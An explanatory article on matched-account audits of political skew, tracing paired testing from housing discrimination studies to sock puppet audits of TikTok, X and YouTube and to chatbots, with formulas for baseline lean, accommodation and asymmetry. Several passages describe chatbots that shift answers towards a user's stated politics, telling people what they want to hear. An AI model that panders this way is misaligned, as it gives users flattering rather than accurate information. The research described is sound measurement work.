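# Matched-account audits of political skew, from social media feeds to AI chatbots

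## What a matched-account audit is and what political skew means

A matched-account audit is an experiment that checks whether a system treats people differently because of their politics. Researchers create several artificial users who differ only in political leaning, have each one use the same system, and compare the results. The technique comes from studies of racial discrimination in housing and hiring. Researchers began applying it to online platforms, including social media feeds, in the 2010s. Since 2023 they have also used it on AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write answers instead of ranking existing posts.

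"Political skew" can mean two things. A system's output may favour one side no matter who the user is, or it may shift towards each user's politics. A system can do both at once, so an audit has to measure them separately.

### Paired testing in housing and hiring

In a paired test, two testers approach the same landlord or estate agent with the same income, references and request. One tester is white and the other is, say, Black. If the agent shows the white tester three flats and the Black tester one, that alone proves little, because someone may have rented the other two between the visits. Over hundreds of pairs, such chance differences even out, and a gap that remains suggests that race is the cause, because it is the only trait the researchers varied.

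In an article on fair housing audits, Oh and Yinger trace the practice to the 1950s, when scholars and community groups ran the first tests together. It became prominent over the next two decades, as American governments passed fair housing laws. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) then extended it nationwide. By its own count, HUD has released four national studies, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. For the 2012 study, trained testers carried out 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, according to *New report demonstrates persistence of housing discrimination*, from the Poverty & Race Research Action Council, an American civil rights organisation. Each pair consisted of a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester with equal personal and financial characteristics. HUD's *Racial and Ethnic Minorities Face More Subtle Housing Discrimination* (2013) reported that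 blatant discrimination had declined, but that minority homeseekers still learned about fewer homes than equally qualified white ones.

Researchers use audits to record what people do because asking them about discrimination does not work well. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) explains that survey and interview questions on the subject encourage people to give the socially acceptable answer.

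Matching two people is hard, however. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) points out that any two testers differ in more than one way, and that testers who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it. Hiring studies often avoid both problems by sending written applications instead of testers. In these correspondence tests, researchers send employers fictitious résumés with equal education and experience, and randomly assign each a name such as "Emily" or "Lakisha". Any consistent difference in replies must then come from the name, though a name, like a political label, can suggest more than the trait being tested. The results are often simple percentages, partly because lawyers and judges have to understand them.

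### From landlords to platforms

Airline booking systems raised a similar problem long before social media. SABRE, which American Airlines built with IBM, listed flights in an order that favoured American's own, and travel agents tended to book the first flight on the screen. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required the owners of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues, who describe this case, doubted that disclosure would help much with modern platforms. Companies guard their ranking code as a trade secret, and even someone with the code could seldom predict its output without the personal data it uses.

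They proposed testing platforms from the outside instead, and compared five ways of auditing an algorithm. A researcher can read the code, ask users what they saw, collect pages with repeated automatic queries, run fake users, or pay real people to act as testers. The fake users, called sock puppets, are accounts or profiles that researchers run to stand in for a kind of person. In a sock puppet audit, computer programs do the job that actors did in the housing studies. Unlike two actors, two programs can behave identically, and a researcher can run thousands of tests with them.

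Sandvig and colleagues were pessimistic about this design because it deceives the platform and feeds it false data that might disturb the results. They also feared that it would breach the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a broad law against unauthorised access to computers. They thought paid human testers were the most promising route. Sock puppets nevertheless became the most popular audit method, as Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023) report in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, because they give the researcher the most control and cost less than recruiting people. But a sock puppet's history is artificial (it may have watched only videos promoting one conspiracy theory), and few real accounts look like that. Juneja and colleagues, who point out this weakness, recruited 99 real YouTube users for their own study.

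Researchers still use the method to study housing. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues applied the paired test to property websites, using sock puppets to build online profiles associated with particular demographic groups. Regulators are also interested in the method, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, includes the sock puppet audit among six methods for inspecting a platform.

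A housing study estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually, while an audit of YouTube or ChatGPT examines a single system with an enormous number of users. The audit's result is therefore not evidence about other platforms, and it may not hold for the same platform after an update.

In a political audit, researchers give each sock puppet a political leaning. On a feed, they usually do this by seeding, which means having the account follow certain people or watch certain videos before measurement starts. With a chatbot, a sentence such as "I'm a conservative" may be enough. A persona cue is anything that indicates the user's politics to the system. Matched accounts, or matched personas, are artificial users that differ only in that cue.

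### How a feed ranks and how a chatbot writes

A feed selects from posts that other people have already written and ranks them, mainly by engagement (likes, shares, comments and watch time). Reddit's r/popular page is a simple case because every visitor sees the same ranking. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for about eleven months to study what kept a post near the top. A post with twice as many comments as another had about 92% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Doubling the votes it had received in the last ten minutes went with 161% higher odds, and doubling its age went with 39% lower odds. These are correlations, since Reddit doesn't publish the exact formula, but they give a fair picture of how the ranking works.

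Most feeds also depend on the user's history. Two people who open TikTok at the same moment see different videos because they have watched, skipped and liked different things. Nobody can study such a feed by looking at one common page, and Chan and colleagues say this is why researchers resort to sock puppets.

A chatbot works from a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of all the text it has so far. Its input combines several kinds of text. The company that runs the chatbot supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The user may have written custom instructions, such as "keep it short" or "I'm a retired teacher in Ohio", which the software adds to every new chat. If the product has a memory, it also adds notes or excerpts from earlier chats. The input also includes the current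 conversation and sometimes the text of web pages that the chatbot has just looked up. A persona cue can appear in nearly any of these texts. A researcher can exclude most of them by sending a stateless query, which is a question sent to the model through its programming interface (API) with no memory, history or account.

The political slant of a chatbot's web sources does not determine the slant of its answers. In late 2025, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots, including Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. Truth Search repeatedly cited a handful of conservative outlets, yet its answers to a Pew Research political quiz placed it in the "outsider left".

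Chatbots also usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Brookings researchers asked every question three times, each time in a new chat, and turned memory off where they could. Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab built to be conservative, changed its answer on 42.5% of the 80 questions.

### Why people measure the politics of chatbots

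Millions of people now get political information from chatbots. Brookings cites research showing that AI summaries make searchers less likely to click through to a web page, and that AI systems can shift opinions through personalised conversation. American conservatives complain that the main chatbots lean left, while liberals suspect the companies of courting the Trump administration. The US government has turned the complaint into a purchasing rule. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), restricts federal agencies to language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".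 The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December, required agencies to write the principles into new contracts and update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a technical summary of the model. If an agency thinks it needs more, it may also request the results of political bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics.

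The rules remain in effect in late 2026, but some agencies apply them more strictly than others. The Department of Energy (2026) passed them on to its purchasing staff in May. On October 20 the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials contract templates for the two principles and called compliance mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has softened its wording. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the agency's new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments, and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The clause also lets the government run its own automatic tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any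 time. It applies from October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking is still to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

### Lean, accommodation and asymmetry

To compare answers, researchers give each one a slant score, which measures how far it favours one political side. A convenient scale runs from -1 to +1, with negative scores for left and positive scores for right. Either human raters or another language model can do the scoring. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot the same set of questions three times: once with no persona cue, once as a liberal and once as a conservative. Call the mean slant scores S(N), S(L) and S(R). The researcher can compute four quantities from these means.

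- Baseline lean, B = S(N), is the average slant when the user gives no persona cue.
- Accommodation to conservatives, D_R = S(R) - S(N), is how far the answers move right for a conservative user.
- Accommodation to liberals, D_L = S(N) - S(L), is how far they move left for a liberal user.
- Asymmetry, A = D_R - D_L, is the difference between the two movements.

The order of subtraction differs between D_R and D_L so that a positive number always means the answers move towards the user's side, and a negative number means they move away from it.

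A chatbot with S(N) = -0.4, S(L) = -0.5 and S(R) = +0.3 has a baseline lean of -0.4, clearly to the left. It moves further left for a liberal, by D_L = -0.4 - (-0.5) = 0.1, and right for a conservative, by D_R = 0.3 - (-0.4) = 0.7, so the asymmetry is 0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6.

It is true here both that the model leans left, which is a claim about B, and that it tells people what they want to hear, which is a claim about D_L and D_R. Neither claim implies the other, as a comparison with other imaginary chatbots shows.

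| Chatbot | S(L) | S(N) | S(R) | D_L | D_R | A | Midpoint of S(L) and S(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left, same for everyone | -0.4 | -0.4 | -0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -0.4 |
| No lean, accommodates both sides equally | -0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The worked example | -0.5 | -0.4 | +0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | -0.1 |
| Slight lean, accommodates both sides equally | -0.5 | -0.1 | +0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | -0.1 |

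People who test the chatbot of the worked example in different ways will disagree about it in good faith. Someone who tests it anonymously will find it left-wing, while a conservative who has mentioned their politics will find it mildly right-wing. A researcher who runs only the two personas and averages their scores will get -0.1, which looks close to balanced because the asymmetry hides most of the lean. Since S(R) is B + D_R and S(L) is B - D_L, their average is B + (D_R - D_L)/2, or B + A/2. In the example, this is -0.4 + 0.3 = -0.1.

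The chatbots in the last two rows of the table have the same score for the liberal persona and the same score for the conservative persona. But one leans heavily left and accommodates conservatives far more than liberals, while the other barely leans and accommodates both sides equally. An audit can tell them apart only if it includes a user who gives no political cue. Without that user, it can still measure the total gap between the personas, S(R) - S(L), which is 0.8 in both rows.

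Asymmetry is also the hardest of these quantities to measure precisely. It equals S(R) + S(L) - 2S(N), so any error in the no-cue score is doubled. If the true S(N) were -0.35 instead of -0.4, the asymmetry would drop from 0.6 to 0.5. If the three means have independent random errors of the same typical size, the error in A is about 2.4 times that size, compared with 1.4 times for the gap between the personas. Each of these differences also has to exceed the noise floor, which is the difference between two identical users or two repeats of the same question. If the scores for two users with no cue can differ by 0.1, the D_L of 0.1 in the example is no evidence that the chatbot accommodates liberals.

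A chatbot can show a large asymmetry even if it applies the same rule to liberals and conservatives. Suppose it moves its answers a fraction k of the way from its baseline B to every user's position, with liberals at -p on the scale and conservatives at +p. Then D_R = k(p - B) and D_L = k(p + B), so the asymmetry is -2kB. Any left-leaning baseline gives a positive asymmetry under this rule, because conservatives are further from it. With k = 0.75 and p at about 0.53, the rule reproduces the worked example exactly. To show that a chatbot panders more to one side, a researcher would have to compare how far its answers moved with how far the baseline was from the users' positions, which requires some estimate of those positions.

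The federal rules apply more clearly to baseline lean than to accommodation. The executive order covers a left lean that a developer deliberately trains into a model, because that is a partisan judgment no user prompted. An answer that shifts right because the user mentioned voting Republican is harder to classify, since the user brought up their politics but didn't ask for a partisan reply. The budget office's example of a bias test may not detect accommodation either. If the paired prompts differ in topic or in side of an issue, and the user stays anonymous, the results can help estimate B but not D_L or D_R.

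## What matched accounts found on TikTok, X and YouTube

A feed, like a chatbot, can have a baseline lean, accommodation and asymmetry. Researchers measure these by scoring the posts the feed selects. In the TikTok audit below, an account's slant score is the share of its political videos that favour Republicans minus the share that favour Democrats. Researchers using matched accounts found a left lean on YouTube, in a study published in 2023, and a right lean on TikTok and X around the 2024 presidential election. On all three platforms, they also found that partisan accounts got more content from their own side.

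### Early audits of Twitter and YouTube

Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021), released politically neutral bots on Twitter (now X). Each bot began by following one news source, and these sources ranged from left to right. The bots then acted at random according to the same rules, so any difference between them came from the starting point and from how Twitter and its users responded. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, cite this study as finding that right-leaning accounts encountered more material from unreliable sources and that Twitter's algorithm tended to push partisan accounts towards centrist content.

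On YouTube, Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained sock puppets to represent five political positions from left to right. According to Ye and colleagues, they found that the platform consistently recommended videos that matched a partisan account's politics. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, published the same year by a group at NYU Abu Dhabi, used artificial users ranging from far left to far right. YouTube drew them away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right, and its recommendations leaned left even for users with no watch history. The two studies are compatible because the first is mainly about accommodation, meaning how closely recommendations match a user's politics, while the second is mainly about the platform's overall lean.

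The Abu Dhabi group audited TikTok next. In *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the group writes that its YouTube project had shown how many things can go wrong in a large sock puppet audit.

### Twenty-one phones a week on TikTok

TikTok's algorithm chooses nearly everything in the For You feed, whereas people on YouTube search, subscribe and often choose the next video themselves. A political skew in the For You feed is therefore less likely to come from the user's own choices. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, May 2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues tested TikTok for such a skew during the presidential campaign. A preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), includes tables that help interpret the result.

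Every week for 27 weeks, starting on 30 April 2024, the team created 21 new TikTok accounts, each on its own phone. Software gave each phone a false location in New York, Texas or Georgia, and a private server gave it a matching internet address. In each state, the team seeded three accounts as Democratic and three as Republican. The remaining three accounts, all in Georgia, received no political seeding. Every account listed its user's age as 22 to 24. At the end of each week, the team wiped the phones for reuse.

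To seed the accounts, the researchers collected 54 partisan channels and paired Democratic with Republican ones that had similar numbers of followers and likes. They kept the ten closest pairs, and later added two more when a couple of Republican channels disappeared. Each account watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels on its side, for one minute per video. After a one-day pause, it scrolled through the For You feed for six days, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. The hourly breaks were meant to avoid TikTok's bot detection.

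The team attempted 567 week-long runs and kept 323. TikTok suspended some accounts, and the Texas phones lost their internet connection in the summer when nobody was available to fix them. The researchers compared accounts in pairs, one from each party in the same state and week, and trimmed the longer run to the length of the shorter. They dropped a pair if either account had seen fewer than 150 videos. The preregistered minimum was 500, which proved too ambitious. Changing the minimum during the study is a weakness, but a modest one because the same minimum applied to both accounts in a pair.

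The accounts received 284,093 recommendations, covering 176,252 different videos. The analysis covers only the videos with an English transcript, about 23% of the total. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, used the transcripts to classify whether each video was political and, if so, whether it supported or attacked one of the parties. GPT-4 broke ties. Three politics students labelled 500 transcripts to check the models. They also labelled a sample of videos without transcripts. A smaller share of these were political, but the political ones divided between the parties in much the same way as those with transcripts.

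### The size of the TikTok gap

Ibrahim and colleagues report that Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-seeded accounts did (one passage gives 11.8%), and that Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. These figures make sense only as percentage points, although the paper writes "%". Opposing content made up 17.1% of the political videos that Democratic accounts saw and 8.1% of those that Republican accounts saw. The difference is nine percentage points, but the share for Democratic accounts is more than twice as large, which is far more than a 7.5% relative increase.

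The shares for each state, summed from the tables in the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, also suggest that the unit is percentage points. All figures are percentages of the political videos seen, and the remaining political videos were neutral.

| State | Own side: Democratic accounts | Own side: Republican accounts | Opposing side: Democratic accounts | Opposing side: Republican accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
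| Georgia | 39.7 | 58.7 | 17.3 | 7.7 |
| New York | 37.0 | 51.6 | 16.4 | 9.1 |
| Texas | 34.2 | 57.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |

The own-side gap here ranges from about 15 points in New York to 23 in Texas. This is wider than the headline figure, which was presumably averaged over accounts or weeks instead of calculated from the pooled videos. The gap has the same direction in all three states.

Nearly all of the difference in opposing content came from attacks on Democrats. These made up 14.2% of the political videos that Democratic accounts saw, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% of those that Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the other party were rare, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican accounts. The opposing videos that Democratic accounts saw were concentrated in subjects such as immigration, crime and foreign policy, while abortion was the main subject for Republican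 accounts.

Both groups' feeds became more one-sided as the election approached, although the team was still seeding the accounts from the same channels. In Georgia, the average slant score went from -0.07 in May to -0.28 in October for Democratic accounts, and from +0.23 to +0.44 for Republican accounts. In New York and Texas, the Democratic accounts had started the summer with scores around zero, so their feeds were a roughly even mix after a day of watching Democratic channels.

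The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had moved towards their own party. This fits the audit, but the sample was 55% Republican and respondents had to recall a year of scrolling. Likes, views and other public engagement figures did not explain the audit's gap in the team's models. The study cannot show whether the gap came from TikTok's ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else.

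### Whether TikTok leaned right or accommodated Republicans more

Republican accounts ended up further right than Democratic accounts ended up left, either because the baseline leaned right or because the feeds adapted more to Republicans. Only the unseeded accounts in Georgia can help distinguish these explanations, and the answer depends on the averaging method.

The preprint gives average slant scores in Georgia of -0.13 for Democratic accounts, +0.05 for unseeded ones and +0.37 for Republican ones. The baseline lean, taken from the unseeded accounts, is slight. Measured from that baseline, accommodation is 0.18 for liberals and 0.32 for conservatives, an asymmetry of 0.14 in favour of Republicans.

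If we instead pool all the political videos each group saw, the three scores become -0.22, +0.17 and +0.51. Accommodation to liberals is 0.39 and to conservatives 0.34. The asymmetry almost disappears (-0.05), leaving a clear lean to the right.

Only 3.8% of the unseeded accounts' labelled videos were political, compared with around 30% for the seeded accounts in the same state, so each unseeded account's score is based on a handful of videos. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't run unseeded accounts in New York and Texas because using more phones at once would have increased the risk of detection. The study is good evidence that TikTok's political recommendations to new partisan accounts favoured the Republican side overall, but much weaker evidence that TikTok accommodated Republicans more than Democrats.

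### A hundred and twenty accounts on X

Ye and colleagues studied X over roughly the same campaign but asked a different question. About half of the posts in X's For You feed come from accounts that the user does not follow. Most earlier audits of the platform compared this feed with a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows. Posts from strangers never appear in the chronological feed, so that comparison does not work for them. The researchers therefore built another baseline from sock puppets.

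The X audit used 120 new accounts in four groups of 30. The neutral accounts followed nobody. Each left-leaning account followed ten news outlets, seven that the media-rating company AllSides classes as centre-left and three it classes as left. It also followed Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and the official accounts of the House and Senate Democrats. The right-leaning accounts followed the equivalent outlets and Republicans. The balanced accounts followed centre-left and centre-right outlets and both presidential candidates. X makes new users pick at least three interests, so a program picked these at random, along with a birth date in the 1990s.

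Ye and colleagues had their accounts follow only media and political figures. Other researchers have copied the follow lists of real people, but Ye's team decided against this because real people also follow footballers, singers and friends, and X's response to those follows could be confused with its response to politics.

The accounts also never liked, shared or replied to anything. Once an account clicks on a post, the algorithm shows it more of the same, which leads to more clicks, and it becomes hard to tell how much of the feed was there at the start. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts would also see different posts and so interact differently, and there is no obvious way to make their interactions equal. Because the accounts didn't interact with posts, the audit covers only what X recommends based on the accounts a user follows, not how its recommendations change once someone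 starts using the site.

A program read each account's For You feed four times a day from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and collected 9.79 million posts. Since people mostly look at the top of a feed, the researchers gave less weight to posts further down. The top fifth of the feed gets about 70% of the total weight. In a feed of 500 posts, the hundredth post counts about 30% as much as the first. An author's exposure, E, is the weighted number of that author's posts per 1,000 posts in the feed.

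To find out whom X promoted to partisan accounts, the researchers compared exposure in the partisan feeds with exposure in the balanced feeds:

amplification = (E_partisan + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) - 1

An author with an exposure of 2 in the balanced feeds and 3.5 in the left-leaning ones has an amplification of (3.5 + 1)/(2 + 1) - 1, or 50%. Adding 1 to both exposures avoids division by zero and keeps authors who rarely appear from getting enormous scores.

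X showed both left- and right-leaning accounts more of the voices they were likely to agree with. Left-leaning accounts saw more of liberal commentators such as Ron Filipkowski, and less of Elon Musk and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Right-leaning accounts saw more conservative influencers and fewer liberal ones. The top voices on each side were boosted by more than 50%, though the accounts had followed only a small set of mostly moderate outlets and politicians. Among the amplified authors, the average boost was slightly larger in left-leaning feeds (36.8%) than in right-leaning feeds (30.3%). This does not show that X catered more to left-leaning accounts overall, because the comparison covers only the 50 authors X recommended most to each group.

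The neutral accounts' feeds leaned right. Among the 20 authors these accounts saw most, right-leaning authors had 30.2% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 12.9%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31.4% and 20.8%. The lean was stronger among the most-seen authors, with a gap of 17 percentage points in the top 20 and 11 in the top 100.

The balanced accounts, however, received a roughly even mix of left and right content. Either these accounts or the ones that followed nobody could represent a user with no political side, but they give different baselines. Someone who follows nobody sees X's defaults, such as popular or trending posts, while someone who follows both Harris and Trump has signaled interest in both. An auditor who reports a baseline lean has to say which kind of user it applies to.

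### The order of comments on TikTok

As well as personalising feeds, TikTok decides the order in which each person sees the comments under a video, and it offers no chronological alternative. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, tested whether this order depends on the user's politics. They review earlier studies of search, which had mixed results. One team found that Google News results followed the presumed politics of trained profiles, while Juneja and colleagues found no personalisation in YouTube search.

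In a pilot, Yan and Wu had accounts passively watch large numbers of partisan videos, as Ibrahim and colleagues had done, but this did not produce meaningful political personalisation. They switched to stronger seeding, in which each account searched by name for five partisan channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watched ten videos from each, repeating this for three days. They then checked whether the For You feeds of their 20 seeded accounts reflected the intended politics, and 17 did. Without this check, an audit could find no difference between liberal and conservative accounts merely because the seeding had failed.

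In April 2025 the 17 accounts and five unseeded ones opened the same 65 election videos, which came from centrist channels and had plenty of comments from both sides. All the accounts saw nearly the same comments. Yan and Wu compared them using the Jaccard distance, which is the number of comments that only one of two accounts saw, divided by the number that at least one of them saw. The average was below 0.08. For example, if two accounts each see 50 comments and have 48 in common, the distance is 4/52, or about 0.077.

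The order of comments varied more. Yan and Wu compared left-leaning with right-leaning accounts, using the differences among accounts of the same leaning as a noise floor. For some videos, opposing accounts differed significantly more than similar ones, and about a quarter of the videos showed high divergence in ranking. A different order doesn't necessarily favour either side, so the researchers looked more closely at five videos. They found preliminary signs that TikTok ranked comments higher for partisan accounts when the comments agreed with their views, though not under every video. This effect is much smaller than the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in the feed.

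### Puppets driven by language models

Most sock puppets follow a script that ignores what posts contain, such as watching every video for ten seconds or collecting posts without interacting with them. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues replaced the script with a language model. They ran 1,120 of these accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the presidential election.

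Each account had one of 14 personas, which the researchers assembled from US census data and the Pew Research Center's typology of political groups. The language model's prompt included the persona. Whenever X showed the account a post, the model chose in character whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts built up different histories based on the posts they happened to see, as people do. They did not write posts, to limit their effect on other users.

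The method also separates what a user does from what the platform knows about the user. In an ordinary audit, an "older conservative" account may differ from a "younger liberal" one both in its stated age and in what it clicks on, so nobody can tell which of these X is responding to. Morosini and colleagues ran 80 accounts for each persona, all with the same prompt. They assigned some of these accounts a different age, gender or location on X but left the prompt alone. For a persona p and two profile ages, they could then estimate

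effect of age = E[Y | age 55, p] - E[Y | age 25, p]

where Y is some property of the feed, such as the share of right-leaning posts, and E is its average over accounts. The language model behaves according to the same persona in both cases, so a consistent difference must start with X's response to the stated age. The difference can then grow, because new recommendations lead to new clicks.

Changing a persona's age, gender or location had almost no effect when averaged over all personas. For individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as expected by chance. This suggests that X responds to these details in ways that depend on the type of user. It also means perhaps half of the significant effects are due to chance, so a claim about any one persona needs a repeat test.

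The political results come instead from comparing each account's algorithmic For You feed with its chronological Following feed. The For You feed contained more right-leaning content and more toxic and polarising content, but not significantly more left-leaning content. X amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning personas, and it reduced left-leaning posts for right-leaning personas.

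This may be consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that left-leaning accounts saw less of prominent conservatives, because the two studies measure amplification from different starting points. A liberal's Following feed probably contains few conservatives, so X can add some and still show that person fewer than it shows someone who follows a balanced mix of accounts.

The main difficulty of a political comparison remains when language models play the personas. A researcher can change the age on a profile without changing the account's behaviour, but X has no profile field for ideology, so it has to infer a user's politics from follows and likes, which the persona controls. Liberal and conservative personas therefore differ in behaviour as well as politics. Morosini and colleagues argue that any bias in how the language model plays a persona cancels out when they compare accounts with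 the same persona. But it doesn't cancel out when they compare a liberal persona with a conservative one. If the model's conservative personas click on angry posts more than real conservatives do, X will adjust their feeds to those clicks, and the audit will record the result as a difference in how X treats conservatives.

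## Follow lists, content supply, engagement and noise as rival explanations

Scripted accounts avoid the problem of a persona that clicks too eagerly, but liberal and conservative accounts still differ in more than politics. They follow or watch different people, who post at different rates and in a different tone. One side may have more posts available, or more popular ones. Even two identical accounts rarely see identical feeds. Any of these can produce a gap between left and right accounts, even if the platform's ranking rule contains nothing about politics.

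### Whom the accounts follow

Suppose a liberal account follows ten news outlets that each post 20 times a day, and a conservative account follows ten commentators who each post 60 times a day. Both also follow the same sports and music accounts, which together post 200 times a day. If the platform lists every post by time, without ranking any of them, politics makes up 50% of the liberal's feed (200 of 400 posts) and 75% of the conservative's (600 of 800).

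An auditor can control for the follow list by comparing two feeds of the same account. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) compared each Twitter account's algorithmic feed with its chronological feed of the people it followed, around the US midterm elections of November 2022. The follow list is the same for both feeds, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

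In September, the team started two accounts for each of ten Senate candidates, five Democrats and their Republican opponents in close races. Each of the 20 accounts initially followed only its candidate. Twice a day, one account in each pair followed six more people whom its existing contacts had retweeted, and the other followed six people from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. The accounts never liked or posted anything. Twitter restricted two of them, which left 18.

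Accounts that started from a Democrat did not always end up with a liberal network, so Duskin and colleagues classified each account by the people it ended up following. They scored each of these people from -1 (left) to +1 (right) based on whose posts that person retweeted. Five accounts had left-leaning networks, five had right-leaning ones, and eight were mixed. From 2 to 25 November, a program recorded the top 50 posts in both feeds twice a day.

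The follow list mattered far more than the ranking. In the chronological feeds, right-leaning accounts saw authors who scored, on average, 1.54 points further right than those left-leaning accounts saw, on a scale that spans two points. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved the average for left-leaning accounts 0.12 points to the right.

The algorithmic feed was further right than the chronological one in all three groups, but for the left-leaning accounts this may only reflect a larger share of authors who stay out of politics. Those authors score 0, which pulls a left-leaning average towards the middle, and election posts made up 30.5% of these accounts' chronological feeds but 24.9% of their algorithmic ones. Such dilution would also pull a right-leaning average towards the middle, yet the right-leaning accounts' algorithmic feeds were further right than their chronological ones. Something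 in the ranking favoured right-leaning authors in those feeds, even if the effect was small.

Right-leaning accounts saw at least one false or unsupported election rumour in 28.3% of their algorithmic sessions, compared with 0.4% for left-leaning accounts. The chronological feeds already differed by 12 percentage points (14.2% against 2.5%), so a large part of the 28-point gap came from whom the accounts followed. An auditor who looked only at the algorithmic feeds would have attributed too much of the gap to the ranking.

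Even when each account's follow list is held fixed, the lists on the two sides can differ. If the people whom conservatives follow post more memes, and Twitter boosts memes, the algorithmic feed will change more for conservatives even if the algorithm has no political rule. Twitter also helped shape the follow lists, since half of the accounts had grown theirs from its suggestions. With five accounts on each side, one unusual network can shift a group's average considerably.

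### Matching the channels by popularity

The TikTok accounts that Ibrahim and colleagues ran only watched videos, so they had no follow lists to hold fixed. The team relied instead on matching its seeding channels by popularity. For a Democratic and a Republican channel, each with F followers and L total likes, they calculated

distance = √((F_D - F_R)² + (L_D - L_R)²)

and kept the pairs with the smallest distances. Channels usually have many times more likes than followers, so this formula matches mainly on likes. The closest pair was about 3,800 apart and the widest, the Democratic politician Jeff Jackson and the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, 13.5 million. A match can also fade. Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson were about 608,000 apart when the team paired them, but a list of large channels in the same preprint gives Sanders 14.4 million likes and Carlson 26.2 million.

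Equally popular channels can still differ in type. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the type of creator they watch, the Republican accounts may have received more Republican videos because independent creators make more of them. Yan and Wu instead matched channels by type, pairing candidates with candidates and cable channels with cable channels, but this left large gaps in popularity. For example, they paired MSNBC, with 3.9 million followers, with Newsmax, which had 162,100.

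Ibrahim and colleagues also checked the seeding videos. Comments agreed with the video about equally often on both sides (60.2% and 59.9%), and similar shares of the videos concerned the election. The Republican videos contained somewhat more attacks on the other party. This difference was not statistically significant, which doesn't rule out an effect, but the share of attacks an account watched during seeding did not predict the share it was recommended afterwards. Republican accounts also watched fewer seeding videos, because some of their channels had published fewer than 50. In Georgia, for example, they averaged 317, against 377 for Democratic accounts. Weaker seeding should have made their feeds less partisan, so this flaw probably works against the study's main result.

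### A lopsided stock of videos

Supply, the stock of political posts available to recommend, can skew a feed even if the seeding is perfect. If 60 of 100 equally appealing political videos favour Republicans and 40 favour Democrats, a ranker that picks at random gives everyone a feed that is 60% Republican. A personalised ranker might instead apply the same rule to everybody, making a video from the user's own side three times as likely to appear as one from the other side.

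| Account | Own side, with 50 videos each | Own side, with 60 Republican and 40 Democratic videos |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 75% | 82% |
| Democratic | 75% | 67% |

With the lopsided stock of content, Republican accounts get 15 percentage points more content from their own side, and Democratic accounts get 15 points more from the opposing side. Ibrahim and colleagues found this pattern on TikTok, and here it comes from a rule that treats the parties alike.

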